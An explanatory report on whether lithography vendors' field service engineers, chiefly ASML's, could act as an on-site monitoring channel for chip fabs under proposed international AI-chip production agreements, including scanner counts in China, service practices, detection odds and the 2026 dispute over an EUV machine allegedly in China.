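# Vendor field service engineers as an on-site monitoring channel for chip fabs

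## Lithography scanners, their makers and the monitoring question

A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, the thin disc from which a chip plant, or fab, makes its chips. The best-known makers are ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon of Japan. All three send field service engineers into their customers' fabs to install, maintain, repair and upgrade the machines. In recent years, AI governance researchers have drafted agreements under which states would limit how many AI chips they make. Such an agreement would need a way to check whether fabs keep to the limit, and the engineers who already work on the scanners might do part of that checking.

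### What a scanner does

In a scanner, light passes through or reflects off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern at a larger size. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto a wafer that the fab has coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The scanner exposes the wafer one small field at a time, with about a hundred fields per wafer. Shen Bo, ASML's China president, said in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) that one machine processes more than 300 wafers an hour. After exposure, the wafer undergoes etching and other treatment, then returns for its next layer. A modern "7 nm" logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

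The textbook formula R = k₁ × λ / NA gives the smallest half-pitch, R, that a scanner can print in one exposure. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics take in. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

DUV (deep ultraviolet) immersion machines, the most advanced kind in use in Chinese fabs, use light of 193 nanometres. They hold a film of purified water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, and in practice they print features down to about 38 nanometres. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which a laser produces by vaporising some 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Nearly every material absorbs this light, so the machines use mirrors instead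 of lenses. The standard EUV machine has a numerical aperture of 0.33 and prints features down to about 13 nanometres in one pass. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) puts its price at around $180 million and that of the newest version at about $380 million.

A name like "7 nm" labels a generation of chips and no longer measures anything on them, but the finest features of a 7 nm chip are still well below the size an immersion machine can print in one exposure. Chinese fabs print them by multi-patterning, which splits one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and prints these one after another, each in the gaps left by the last. The result depends on overlay, the accuracy with which one exposure lands on another. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives an overlay error of 2.5 nanometres between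 matched machines for the NXT:1980i, the ASML model most common in China.

Multi-patterning with DUV machines can produce 7 nm chips, but it is expensive. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without using EUV machines. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attributes China's 7 nm chips to stockpiled DUV machines from ASML. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does with EUV. They also cite estimates that SMIC's next process, at 5 nm, costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 percent. Gilli and colleagues expect multi-patterning to become less and less competitive from 5 nm on.

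AI chip production is harder to monitor because nothing about an immersion scanner marks it as an AI-chip machine. The same NXT:1980i can also print ordinary chips for cars and home appliances, where Shen saw most of China's demand. The difference is in how many times the fab exposes each layer and which masks it uses.

### Who makes the machines

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. The Dutch government, under US pressure, blocked the first sale of one to China in 2019, and ASML says it has never shipped one there. For immersion scanners, Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's share of shipments at 90 percent, while Low, Turner and Dean (2026) put its market share at 98.7 percent in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. By either figure, Nikon, the only other established maker of immersion scanners, has at most a tenth of the market.

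*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the trade, rates Nikon's machines as good as ASML's but says Nikon still cannot get them into advanced fabs, so quality may not be the reason for their absence. A supply-chain executive told Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* that most Chinese production lines still run on ASML or Nikon equipment, though often on older models. Canon sells neither EUV nor immersion scanners. Its lithography machines are used for coarser layers and older kinds of chip, so a Canon engineer may well work in an advanced fab, but not on the machines that limit what the fab can make.

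A Chinese maker has now joined them. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* puts its planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 immersion systems ASML shipped in 2025. Based on how long ASML took, Low and colleagues think forecasts of Chinese immersion machines at commercial scale should take the mid-2030s as their starting point. The numbers are small, but ASML engineers will have no reason to visit these machines.

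### How many are in China

The published counts come from think tanks, journalists and one remark by an ASML executive, and they do not all count the same thing.

The most detailed figure is 343 immersion machines delivered to China since 2012. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) publicized it in October 2026, and WinFuture traces it to an analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS). The total includes 270 NXT:1980i models, 22 of the newer NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i. These add up to 298, although WinFuture gives 296. About 45 machines have no model name, and it is unclear whether any of them are Nikon's. More importantly, nobody outside the industry seems to know how many of the delivered machines still run.

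More than half of the 343 arrived recently. CTS estimates that Chinese firms took 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion. ASML's accounts do not allow a direct check, but Fedasiuk and Torres get the same number for 2024 by multiplying the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped worldwide that year by Chinese buyers' 70 percent share of its immersion sales. The match is weaker support than it appears, because CTS may have done the same calculation.

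Three weeks after Shilov's article, Chiu (2026) repeated the figure in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* but changed its meaning, writing that China relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking. That would be true only if every machine delivered were working and used for advanced chips, which the CTS count does not show. The lower figure, "more than 300", comes from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) and refers to machines thought to be running, but IO+ gives no source for it. @lithos_graphein also gives no source for an estimate of 350 in operation.

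The term "DUV" is ambiguous. As the newsletter SemiAnalysis points out, it covers immersion scanners and two older families of scanner that use no water. Low and colleagues, citing the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, say that China imported about 180 "DUV machines" between 2021 and 2024. That figure can hardly cover every type, because ASML shipped 374 DUV machines in 2024 alone, and China's share of its system sales that year was 41 percent.

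Then there is 1,400, which sounds like a rival estimate and is really a different quantity. Shen told TMTPost in November 2023 that by the end of that year ASML would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography *and metrology* machines in China, counting from its first delivery in 1988. Metrology machines measure wafers and print nothing, and Shen gave no split between the two. The number also predates two years of very heavy buying. (A further figure from the same period, 600 machines for China, was simply a mistake. An ASML representative told Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) that 600 was the company's target for yearly capacity worldwide.)

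On the best available evidence, therefore, China had received roughly 340 immersion scanners by early 2026, along with a much larger stock of older equipment. An unknown share of the immersion scanners is running. EUV machines are tracked far more closely. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) describes an ASML document that lists 314 machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China.

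### What an agreement would need to know

AI chips are small, easy to ship and hard to track once they leave the fab. The machines that print them are few and very large, and nearly all come from one company. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, gives this concentration as its main reason for thinking states could monitor chip production. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let its governing council cap the yearly output of AI chips and would halt their production wherever monitoring is not feasible.

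Scanners matter to a cap because their number limits how many chips a fab can make, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) observes. Figures from Fedasiuk and Torres allow a rough estimate of that limit. An immersion machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour, day and night, makes at most 2.4 million passes a year, so 90 machines make at most 216 million. If a 7 nm wafer needs 80 passes, those machines can process at most 2.7 million wafers a year. If a dozen of the wafer's layers need four exposures each instead of one, it needs 116 passes and the total falls to about 1.9 million.

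But a real fab prints its coarser layers on cheaper dry scanners, so its immersion scanners can process more wafers than this. The scanner count therefore gives a ceiling on output only to someone who also knows how many immersion passes each wafer takes. A monitor needs to know both where the machines are and how the fab uses them.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) goes through the ways in which a state could make AI chips in secret. It could declare its machines honestly and under-report what they produce, it could put undeclared machines into a declared fab, or it could run a fab that nobody knows about. A declared machine might also move. That leaves a monitor with three questions:

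1. Is a known machine still in its declared place?
2. Does the fab use it as declared?
3. Are there machines that nobody declared?

There is already concern that lithography scanners are reaching firms barred from buying them. US export rules bar certain Chinese firms from buying immersion machines that other Chinese firms may buy, and *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) says that the barred firms can obtain them illegally through the permitted ones. In 2026 the US commerce secretary told ASML that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it, and *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) notes that no evidence has become public. ASML argued in part that such a machine needs constant servicing, so nobody could move or run one without the company noticing.

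A scanner's use is harder to verify than its location. A scanner can be at its declared location and still print AI accelerators on the night shift. Inspecting the chips it makes may not reveal this either, because a chip's outward appearance shows little about what it does, according to the draft treaty's own commentary.

*How to Catch a GPU* argues that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because it is infeasible to build a large and complex enough plant in secret. If so, an undeclared scanner in a known fab is a likelier problem than a covert fab. It could be one of the new Chinese machines, or one of the 343 delivered scanners, if its location is no longer known.

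Inspectors could help answer all three questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes human inspectors in fabs, along with cameras and employee interviews, to check claimed capacity and look for unauthorised production. But states would first have to agree to let the inspectors in, and the inspectors would have to learn how a very complicated machine works.

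Service engineers are a candidate for monitoring because they are already trained and working inside fabs. Gilli and colleagues report that ASML has roughly 10,000 customer-support engineers working twelve-hour day and night shifts in its customers' fabs worldwide, and that each trains for close to a year before working on a machine unsupervised. The company expected to have more than 1,600 employees of all kinds in China by the end of 2023. One industry expert cited by CNAS says that ASML's machines need maintenance by the company about every six months. The engineers are outsiders in that ASML, not the fab, pays them. They have access only while the customer wants them there and governments allow the work. The Senate version of the MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would end the servicing of immersion scanners in China.

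## How maintenance engineers work inside a chip fab

What an engineer could confirm about a scanner depends on how often engineers work on it and which tasks they do. Most public information about this work comes from ASML's careers pages and job advertisements, so it reflects how the company wants recruits to see the job.

### The workforce

ASML's field service engineers belong to its Customer Support department. The department has roughly 10,000 people, but not all of them repair machines. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 also includes applications specialists among them, who help customers get better results from the scanners. ASML's careers page *Customer Support* says the department works on more than 5,000 lithography machines.

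Two people per machine is too few for constant attendance, because the staff work shifts. The engineer in ASML's *Field Service Engineer*, an advertisement for a job in Arizona, works three or four 12-hour shifts a week, an average of 42 hours out of 168. Keeping one position filled day and night therefore takes four people. More than 1,000 of the department's staff work at headquarters in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands. If the 10,000 includes them, the other 9,000 can fill about 2,250 positions at any one time, or fewer than one for every two machines. Holidays, training and travel lower the figure further. EUV machines probably take more than their share of the staff on duty.

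According to ASML's *Become a customer support engineer*, frontline engineers work at one customer's fab, while others travel to breakdowns, installations and relocations. Each engineer specialises in one of three product lines: EUV, DUV, or metrology and inspection. The engineer who knows a fab's immersion scanners best may therefore know little about its measuring machines.

ASML has over 1,600 support engineers in Taiwan, who mainly serve TSMC, according to its *Taiwan at a glance*. The company has four sites close to its customers in South Korea and lists eight main support locations in the United States. ASML's *Working in China* (2026) lists 12 customer support sites on the Chinese mainland.

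ASML appears to have fewer service staff per machine in China than its worldwide average. It expected to have about 1,600 employees there at the end of 2023. Even if all of them had worked in support, there would have been little more than one person for each of the nearly 1,400 machines there. The comparison is rough because only the Chinese machine count includes metrology machines.

### Installation and acceptance

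A scanner reaches the fab in components. ASML's engineers in Shanghai unload these and check them for damage, then assemble, align and test the machine, according to the company's job advertisement *Customer Support Engineer*. In the United States, ASML hires mechanical installers and system integration engineers separately. In Wuxi, near Shanghai, it advertises for a "UIR" engineer, who handles upgrades, installations and relocations.

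The last stage is qualification, in which the engineers show that the machine meets its specification. ASML's *Upgrade Install and Relocation Engineer* describes a fixed sequence of tests, similar to the one the machine already went through in Veldhoven. The customer normally accepts the machine based on these results. Qualification also gives ASML measurements from one machine at one site, which could help determine the machine's location.

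There is little public evidence on how long installation takes. ASML shipped its first EXE:5200B, a new and very complicated EUV model, in early April 2025 and had shown that it met full specification at a customer's site by the end of the year. Installation therefore took at most about nine months. The NXT:1980i is a much older design that ASML's engineers have installed many times, so installing one should take far less time, probably weeks.

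### Maintenance and repair

Before scheduled maintenance, the engineer agrees on a time window with the customer, because a scanner can't print wafers while it is being serviced. ASML says that a machine that is down can cost the customer thousands of euros a minute. Even at €1,000 a minute, one 12-hour shift of lost production would cost €720,000. ASML expects all the parts, tools and information that the job might need to be ready when the window opens.

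The fab's own staff may take part in the work. ASML's *DUV Field Servie Engineer (이천/청주)*, a job advertisement for two sites in South Korea, describes an engineer who coordinates a team that includes the client's personnel. Afterwards the engineer packs and returns the tools and removed parts, then completes the paperwork. ASML reports that it reused 90 percent of the parts returned from the field and its factories in 2025.

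In an emergency repair, the first-line engineer at the fab tries to diagnose the fault and, if that fails, hands it to a second line of specialists. For DUV machines in China, some of these specialists work from Shanghai. According to ASML's *Regional Technical Support Engineer*, they take on problems that local branches across the country could not solve and travel for half of their working time.

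Other specialists never need to enter the fab. ASML's Global Support Center has staff in South Korea who diagnose faults on customers' machines around the world, according to ASML's *GSC EUV Korea engineer_Computer System*. Techniekwerkt.nl's *Global support center engineer* explains that the centre also watches machines for early signs of trouble so that it can prevent some breakdowns. Each fault the centre solves or prevents remotely means one fewer visit to the fab. The toolmaker still gets information about the machine, but without sending anyone on site.

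Each handover between these layers produces documents. ASML's job ad *Field Service Engineer*, for a post in Hefei, another Chinese chipmaking city, lists shift notes, work orders, field service reports and system problem reports. An engineer's employer therefore has a written record of the work, separate from any the fab keeps.

A scanner's light source has its own engineers. Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, makes the lasers for ASML's scanners. ASML's *Customer Support Engineer*, a job advertisement for Beijing, describes a role installing, repairing, upgrading and doing preventive maintenance on Cymer equipment, and handling some faults by telephone. One scanner can therefore bring in two kinds of specialist on different schedules.

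### Upgrades, moves and removal

In 2025 ASML's engineers upgraded NXE:3800E machines already in customers' fabs to the full specification of 220 wafers an hour. They did enough of these upgrades to shift a substantial part of the year's EUV revenue from the accounts for new machines to those for installed ones. A monitor who knew only which model a fab had originally received could therefore underestimate the fab's output.

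Such visits should be rare in China. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reports that current rules let ASML carry out basic maintenance there but restrict upgrades that would materially improve performance. Other suppliers have stepped in, and they do not tell ASML what they change.

CNAS writes that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance that only ASML can provide. But Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have obtained wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems on secondary markets, and that some of these parts come from machines dismantled abroad. ASML's software is probably harder to replace. The company says its machines could not print the ever-smaller features of advanced chips without the control software it writes, and its remote specialists use its own diagnostic tools. So a fab can replace some of what ASML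 supplies, but it loses some performance and reliability, and outsiders cannot easily measure how much.

Relocating a scanner repeats much of the installation work. Engineers have to reassemble it, align it and test it again before it can print to specification, and ASML sends the same kind of team. The customer needs this help mostly at the destination. Taking a machine out of service and crating it also takes skill, but a fab willing to risk some damage could attempt it alone.

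Fabs seldom scrap the machines they remove, and a scanner that disappears from one fab has most likely gone to another. ASML estimates that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and many customers sell machines they no longer need. ASML refurbishes some of these, including older models at Linkou in Taiwan, and its engineers then support the new owner.

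### The six-month figure

*The Lithography Loophole*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, states the six-month maintenance interval as fact but cites only CNAS, which took the figure from one unnamed expert. The two publications therefore provide only one piece of evidence for it.

ASML's pages describe much more frequent contact. Its *Field Service Engineer* posting for Hwaseong, South Korea, describes monitoring, maintaining and optimising equipment "on a daily basis". ASML's *CS* advertisement for DUV engineers in Taichung calls for on-site support in rotating day and night shifts. The Shanghai advertisement names three districts, which suggests ASML places its people near particular fabs in China as well.

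Both accounts could be true. Maintenance plans for fab equipment usually have several tiers, with small jobs every week or month and larger ones every six or twelve months, and the expert may have had one of the larger services in mind. Six months would then be a reasonable estimate of the time between major services, but a poor estimate of the time between visits, at least in a large fab where ASML's engineers work every day. Visits might be closer to six months apart in a small fab with a few scanners and capable technicians.

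### Access rules and service contracts

Chipmakers guard their processes closely and seldom publish their rules for outside staff. In general, fabs keep personal phones and cameras out of the cleanroom, limit each badge to the areas its holder needs, and escort short-term visitors. An engineer who works nights on the same row of scanners is unlikely to be escorted at all times, but practice surely varies. A camera ban would limit monitoring considerably, since the engineer could report only from memory and the service records.

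According to the Arizona advertisement, the engineer assesses safety risks before starting work, spends more than half of the time in the cleanroom and may wear a full suit there for 12 hours. The engineer must also be legally authorised to handle technology controlled by US export rules, so the US government already has some say over who may do the job. For remote support, the fab has to let the machine's data leave the building.

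The service contract determines how maintenance is divided between the fab and the toolmaker. Makers of fab equipment generally offer several levels of service, from full-service agreements, under which their own engineers do nearly all the work, to spare parts and labour billed by the job. Under the lighter contracts, the fab's technicians handle routine upkeep and call the toolmaker for harder faults. ASML helps its customers do their share of the work. Its advertisements list transferring know-how to the customer among the duties of Customer Support, and its training centres in Taiwan teach customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain the machines.

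The service business is large. ASML's sales of service and "field options", meaning upgrades to installed machines, rose 26 percent to €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its total sales. That averages about €1.6 million per machine across 5,000 machines, although EUV machines surely account for more than their share. ASML attributes the increase partly to certain customers using their machines more. Heavier use wears out more parts, and some contracts may also charge by usage, in which case ASML would need to know how heavily those machines are used.

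The number of visits is therefore partly a commercial choice. A fab that wanted fewer outsiders in its cleanroom could train more of its own people and buy a smaller contract. A fab could also do this just to save money, and a monitor would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

Nikon and Canon also run their own service organisations, partly through regional subsidiaries such as Nikon Precision in the United States. ASML has a broadly similar structure, with local branches that call on specialists elsewhere. The main difference is probably that Nikon and Canon station fewer engineers at each fab. Nikon has little reason to keep a team on site around the clock at a fab with two of its immersion scanners and 20 from ASML, so its engineers are more likely to come by appointment. Canon's coarser machines should need less attention than immersion scanners. There seems to be no public count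 of either company's lithography engineers to test this against.

### One scanner's year

A worked example shows how much the contract matters. Take an immersion scanner that has been running for two years in a fab outside China, where ASML has no resident team. The six-month interval between major services comes from the expert whom CNAS cites. Every other figure is an assumption:

- Each major service takes four days.
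- In each of the other ten months, an ASML engineer comes for a one-day check.
- The scanner breaks down four times. ASML solves one fault remotely and sends an engineer for two days for each of the others.
- The fab buys one upgrade, which takes five days.

| Months | Work on the scanner (assumed) | Days with an ASML engineer | Days without |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Two checks, one repair, one major service | 8 | 82 |
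| April–June | Three checks, one remote repair, one upgrade | 8 | 83 |
| July–September | Two checks, one repair, one major service | 8 | 84 |
| October–December | Three checks, one repair | 5 | 87 |
| Whole year | | 29 | 336 |

On these assumptions, an ASML engineer is at the scanner on 29 days a year, about one day in 13, and the longest gap between visits is roughly a month. If the same scanner were in China and did not get the upgrade, an engineer would be there on 24 days a year.

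Now suppose the fab's technicians take over the monthly checks and all the repairs, and the fab buys no upgrade. ASML's engineers then come only for the two major services, so they are there eight days a year, with nearly six months between visits.

A large fab with a resident team is at the other extreme, with ASML staff in the building every day of the year. The team may still work on this scanner on only 29 days a year, but on any of the other 336 an engineer could walk past it on the way to another machine.

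## What a service visit can confirm about a scanner's location

An engineer who services a scanner knows which machine it is and which building it is in. A monitor can use that knowledge only if the toolmaker records the machine's location and keeps the record current through later visits.

### From serial number to address

Toolmakers do not publish their procedures for this. ASML's job advertisements name some of the documents, though, and usual practice with expensive industrial equipment suggests the rest. The link probably forms in roughly these steps:

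1. The toolmaker gives the scanner a serial number at the factory. The sales contract, export papers and shipping documents connect that number to a customer and a delivery address.
2. Engineers install the scanner and run the acceptance tests. The results carry the serial number, the site and the date.
3. When the scanner needs work, the toolmaker opens a work order for that serial number at that site, and an engineer travels there.
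4. The engineer reads the serial number on the nameplate and again in the machine's software.
5. The engineer compares the scanner with its service history, such as the parts that earlier visits replaced and the upgrades it has received.
6. The engineer files a dated service report and returns the removed parts, many of which have serial numbers of their own.

A fab that wanted to pass off one NXT:1980i as another could swap the nameplates in minutes, but the machine's other identifying features would be much harder to fake. Every projection lens has its own small errors, which the scanner measures and corrects. The toolmaker has the values from the acceptance tests. A different machine running on copied values would print badly, and an engineer who came to fix it would probably discover that the values belonged to another lens.

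An engineer who identifies a scanner in person can also confirm its location, having traveled there. A remote connection is weaker evidence because the fab controls the network between the scanner and the toolmaker and can route the traffic through another site. Remote data might still hint at a move, since engineers have to realign a relocated scanner, which would abruptly change its settings. But a large repair can have the same effect.

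A visit shows where the scanner was on one day, and a monitor can use repeated visits to infer whether it could have been used elsewhere in between. Taking down an immersion scanner, moving it and getting it to print to specification again probably takes weeks, and moving it back would take weeks more. If engineers find the same scanner in the same bay in March and again in April, it almost certainly made no chips elsewhere in between. Six months between visits would allow a round trip, but the fab would lose much of the machine's output for a few months of secret production, so a fab that secretly moves a scanner most likely doesn't plan to return it.

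### When a scanner goes quiet

A working scanner wears out parts and develops faults, so its owner keeps asking for help. If the service calls, parts orders and remote data all stop, the toolmaker has reason to wonder where the machine is.

A toolmaker can lose contact with a scanner for many innocent reasons. The fab may have switched the scanner off for lack of orders, or stripped it for parts to keep others running. It may never have unpacked the scanner, which is plausible in China after two years of very heavy buying. Many fabs would rather do their own maintenance or hire a local contractor, and one that expects new export restrictions may have stocked up on parts. Some cut the remote connection to protect their process data. The fab could also have sold the scanner openly to someone who doesn't want a service contract, or a government may have told the toolmaker to stop its visits.

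What a lack of service contact shows depends on the kind of machine. According to Gilli and colleagues, an EUV machine needs continual calibration and an uninterrupted supply of spare parts, software updates and hands-on work from ASML. A machine that has received none of these for months has very likely stopped printing wafers, but it could be anywhere, including in a laboratory where engineers want to take it apart. Gilli and colleagues think those engineers could learn about individual components and subsystems, but not how to make them all work together. An inoperable EUV machine in a country barred from having one would therefore breach export controls without adding to that country's chip output.

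An immersion scanner can keep printing after a fab stops placing orders with ASML. Chinese fabs already buy parts for these machines on secondary markets and use other suppliers for some of the service work, so a lack of orders is weak evidence that a scanner has stopped and even weaker evidence that it has moved.

False alarms would also outnumber real ones if secret moves are rare. If, for example, 30 of 300 scanners go quiet in a year for innocent reasons and three because someone moved them secretly, 30 of the 33 alarms would be false. A monitor could not accuse anyone on that basis, but 33 scanners are few enough to visit and check.

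### How soon a visit would reveal a move

If an engineer visits a scanner every 26 weeks, the interval an industry expert gave CNAS, and someone removes it at a random time between visits, the next visit is equally likely to be any time from zero to 26 weeks away. An engineer who notices at that visit that the scanner is missing therefore does so 13 weeks after its removal, on average.

Some scanners get no visits, though, and some visits fail. Suppose that 80 percent of the machines are under toolmaker service, and that a visit notices an absence 95 percent of the time. (In the other 5 percent, the fab might postpone the appointment with a good excuse or show the engineer a similar machine.) If one machine, chosen at random, goes missing, the chance that a visit notices within one 26-week cycle is

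0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

The remaining 0.24 consists of 0.04 from visits that fail and 0.20 from machines that nobody visits. More visits reduce only the 0.04. After two cycles the chance rises to 0.80 × (1 − 0.05²), or 0.798, and further visits cannot raise it above 0.80.

The figure of 0.76 also holds only if the missing scanner is a random one. A fab signs its own service contracts, so it knows which of its scanners the toolmaker services. Let *q* be the probability that the missing scanner is self-maintained, meaning that the fab's own staff or a local contractor services it. The chance of noticing that it is missing within a cycle is then (1 − *q*) × 0.95.

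| How the fab picks the scanner to move | *q* | Chance that a visit notices within a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Usually a self-maintained one | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Only self-maintained ones | 1.00 | 0 |

The bottom row is the realistic one for a fab that is cheating on purpose. If the fab moves only scanners that it maintains itself, the chance of noticing any of them is zero, no matter how many it moves. If it instead picked three scanners at random, the chance of noticing at least one would be nearly 99 percent, assuming that each is noticed or missed independently.

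If the same 80 percent applied to the 343 immersion scanners delivered to China, the toolmaker would not visit about 69 of them. At 116 passes per wafer, those 69 scanners could together process at most about 1.4 million wafers a year.

A fab could also end a scanner's service contract, maintain the machine itself, and move it a few months later. The toolmaker would at least know that the contract had been cancelled, so a monitor with access to service records should watch cancellations at least as closely as visit reports. Someone else would have to check the scanners the toolmaker no longer visits.

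### The 2026 dispute over an EUV machine

In 2026 the US government questioned ASML's claim to know where its machines are. The dispute was about EUV machines, which should be the easiest to track.

In *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, on 5 May, TechCrunch asked ASML's chief executive about reports that former ASML engineers in China had reverse-engineered the company's technology. Fouquet answered that ASML knows where all the tools it has shipped are. He said that customers are using them and ASML tracks them, or that they have been dismantled and ASML has them back. *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* (Loizos, 2026) later described this as a claim about every machine ASML has ever shipped, but in context Fouquet was talking about EUV machines. ASML has also sold thousands of older scanners, many of which have since changed owners, and nothing he said shows that the company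 tracks those.

By then the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already raised the matter with ASML in several private meetings, at least one of them in April. After the April meeting, ASML circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China", according to TechSpot. Fouquet's assurance in May may therefore have been partly a reply to an accusation that was not yet public. Bloomberg first reported it on 19 June.

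Anonymous senior American officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV-related components and special transport equipment to China, but they would not produce it, citing its sensitivity. They did not say they had proof that a machine was there. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any. ASML repeatedly asked for the evidence and received none, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, which also quotes people briefed on the allegation as calling it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Gore-Langton notes that Washington had aired similar suspicions before, also without evidence.

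In its document, ASML counts 340 EUV machines, 26 of them decommissioned. It states that it automatically detects any interruption, odd behaviour or loss of connection across the fleet, and that customers cannot move a machine without ASML because it needs special handling. The company also told American officials that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. Fouquet had added that ASML's staff in China have no access to EUV technology, documents or training, so China has no one trained by ASML on the machines.

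The machine's weight, about 180 tonnes, also supports ASML's case. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, points out that it travels in large cargo planes and then needs extensive installation and calibration. Liu also reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea that one had slipped into China.

These are good arguments against a complete, working ASML EUV machine being in China, but they are much weaker against components being there. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, reports that ASML denied having shipped to China any EUV machine or any "component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". This does not cover parts that fit both EUV and DUV machines. If the officials' evidence concerns such parts, the officials and ASML could both be telling the truth about the same shipments.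 The Economist found that many industry experts thought a whole machine highly unlikely, while some believed that components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Gilli and colleagues count about 5,000 suppliers and some 700,000 parts in each machine, so this would be hard to rule out from ASML's own records.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year and was testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It had not yet made a working chip. A source who told American officials about an EUV machine in China could have meant this prototype rather than a machine built by ASML, although no official has suggested so in public.

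ASML and the US government both have other interests in the matter. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from already permitted sales to China, according to Loizos. An illegal shipment would put that revenue at risk, which would also make it painful for ASML to admit that it had lost a machine. The American accusation became public while Washington was pressing its allies to accept the MATCH Act. The Economist reports that some European officials and executives suspect the administration of trying to push ASML to move more of its business to the United States.

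### Who could have investigated

The Dutch authorities are the obvious investigators, since ASML exports under Dutch licences. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met Lutnick in Washington within days of the Bloomberg story. His public remarks there were about the MATCH Act, as Sterling and Alper reported in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. On 2 July he told The Economist that his government was not then investigating the allegation but would if there were something to investigate.

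Hoogeveen, a member of parliament for JA21, had asked in writing whether the Americans had handed over any evidence. In his answers of 10 July, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) declined to say. He wrote that the authorities act when enforcement work gives them cause, that it currently did not, and that the Dutch authorities decide on enforcement on the basis of Dutch law and objective facts. He also agreed with Hoogeveen that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls. A week earlier, in the cover note to the draft answers, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), foreign ministry officials had described the Bloomberg article as sharing *geruchten* (rumours).

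The US Commerce Department enforces American export rules and could presumably demand records from ASML's American subsidiaries, such as Cymer. But neither the US nor the Dutch government can search a laboratory in Shenzhen, and China has no obvious reason to let them in.

No supporting evidence had become public by 29 July, when Gilli and colleagues wrote about the dispute. Since then, the US government does not appear to have shown publicly that a machine is in China, and no independent body appears to have publicly confirmed ASML's count.

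### What ASML's records could prove to a sceptical government

A government that distrusts ASML could still check ASML's list, and for EUV machines most of the checking is practical. The 314 machines in use are in a fairly small number of fabs, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where American officials could ask for access. An official would find each machine, read its serial number and compare its settings and service history with ASML's records.

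The official would have to see nearly all of the 340 machines, because the accusation concerns a single one. If that machine were missing, a random sample of 34 would have only a one-in-ten chance of including it. A small sample is enough in ordinary auditing to show whether errors are common, but only a full count can properly answer this accusation.

The 26 decommissioned machines deserve the most attention because they no longer send data, so their absence from the network raises no suspicion. To hide the removal of a machine still in use, someone would have to fake its data. Fouquet's statement implies that ASML took back all 26. To support that statement, the company could show the remains, or dismantling records that list the serial numbers of the main modules and what became of each one.

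A list of 340 machines with known locations proves little if ASML built 341, so a government could check the total against outside evidence. ASML's EUV machines use mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, two German suppliers that should both know how many sets they delivered. Allowing for spares and test equipment, those numbers should match the number of machines. Export licences and air freight records would provide a further check. To hide a machine, ASML would have to persuade all these companies to deceive the government in the same way, which is hard to believe for the sake of one illegal sale.

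A full count with these cross-checks should convince a reasonable sceptic that no complete ASML EUV machine is missing. It would do little to test the allegation about components, because a count of machines does not track each spare part. It would also provide no evidence about the Shenzhen prototype.

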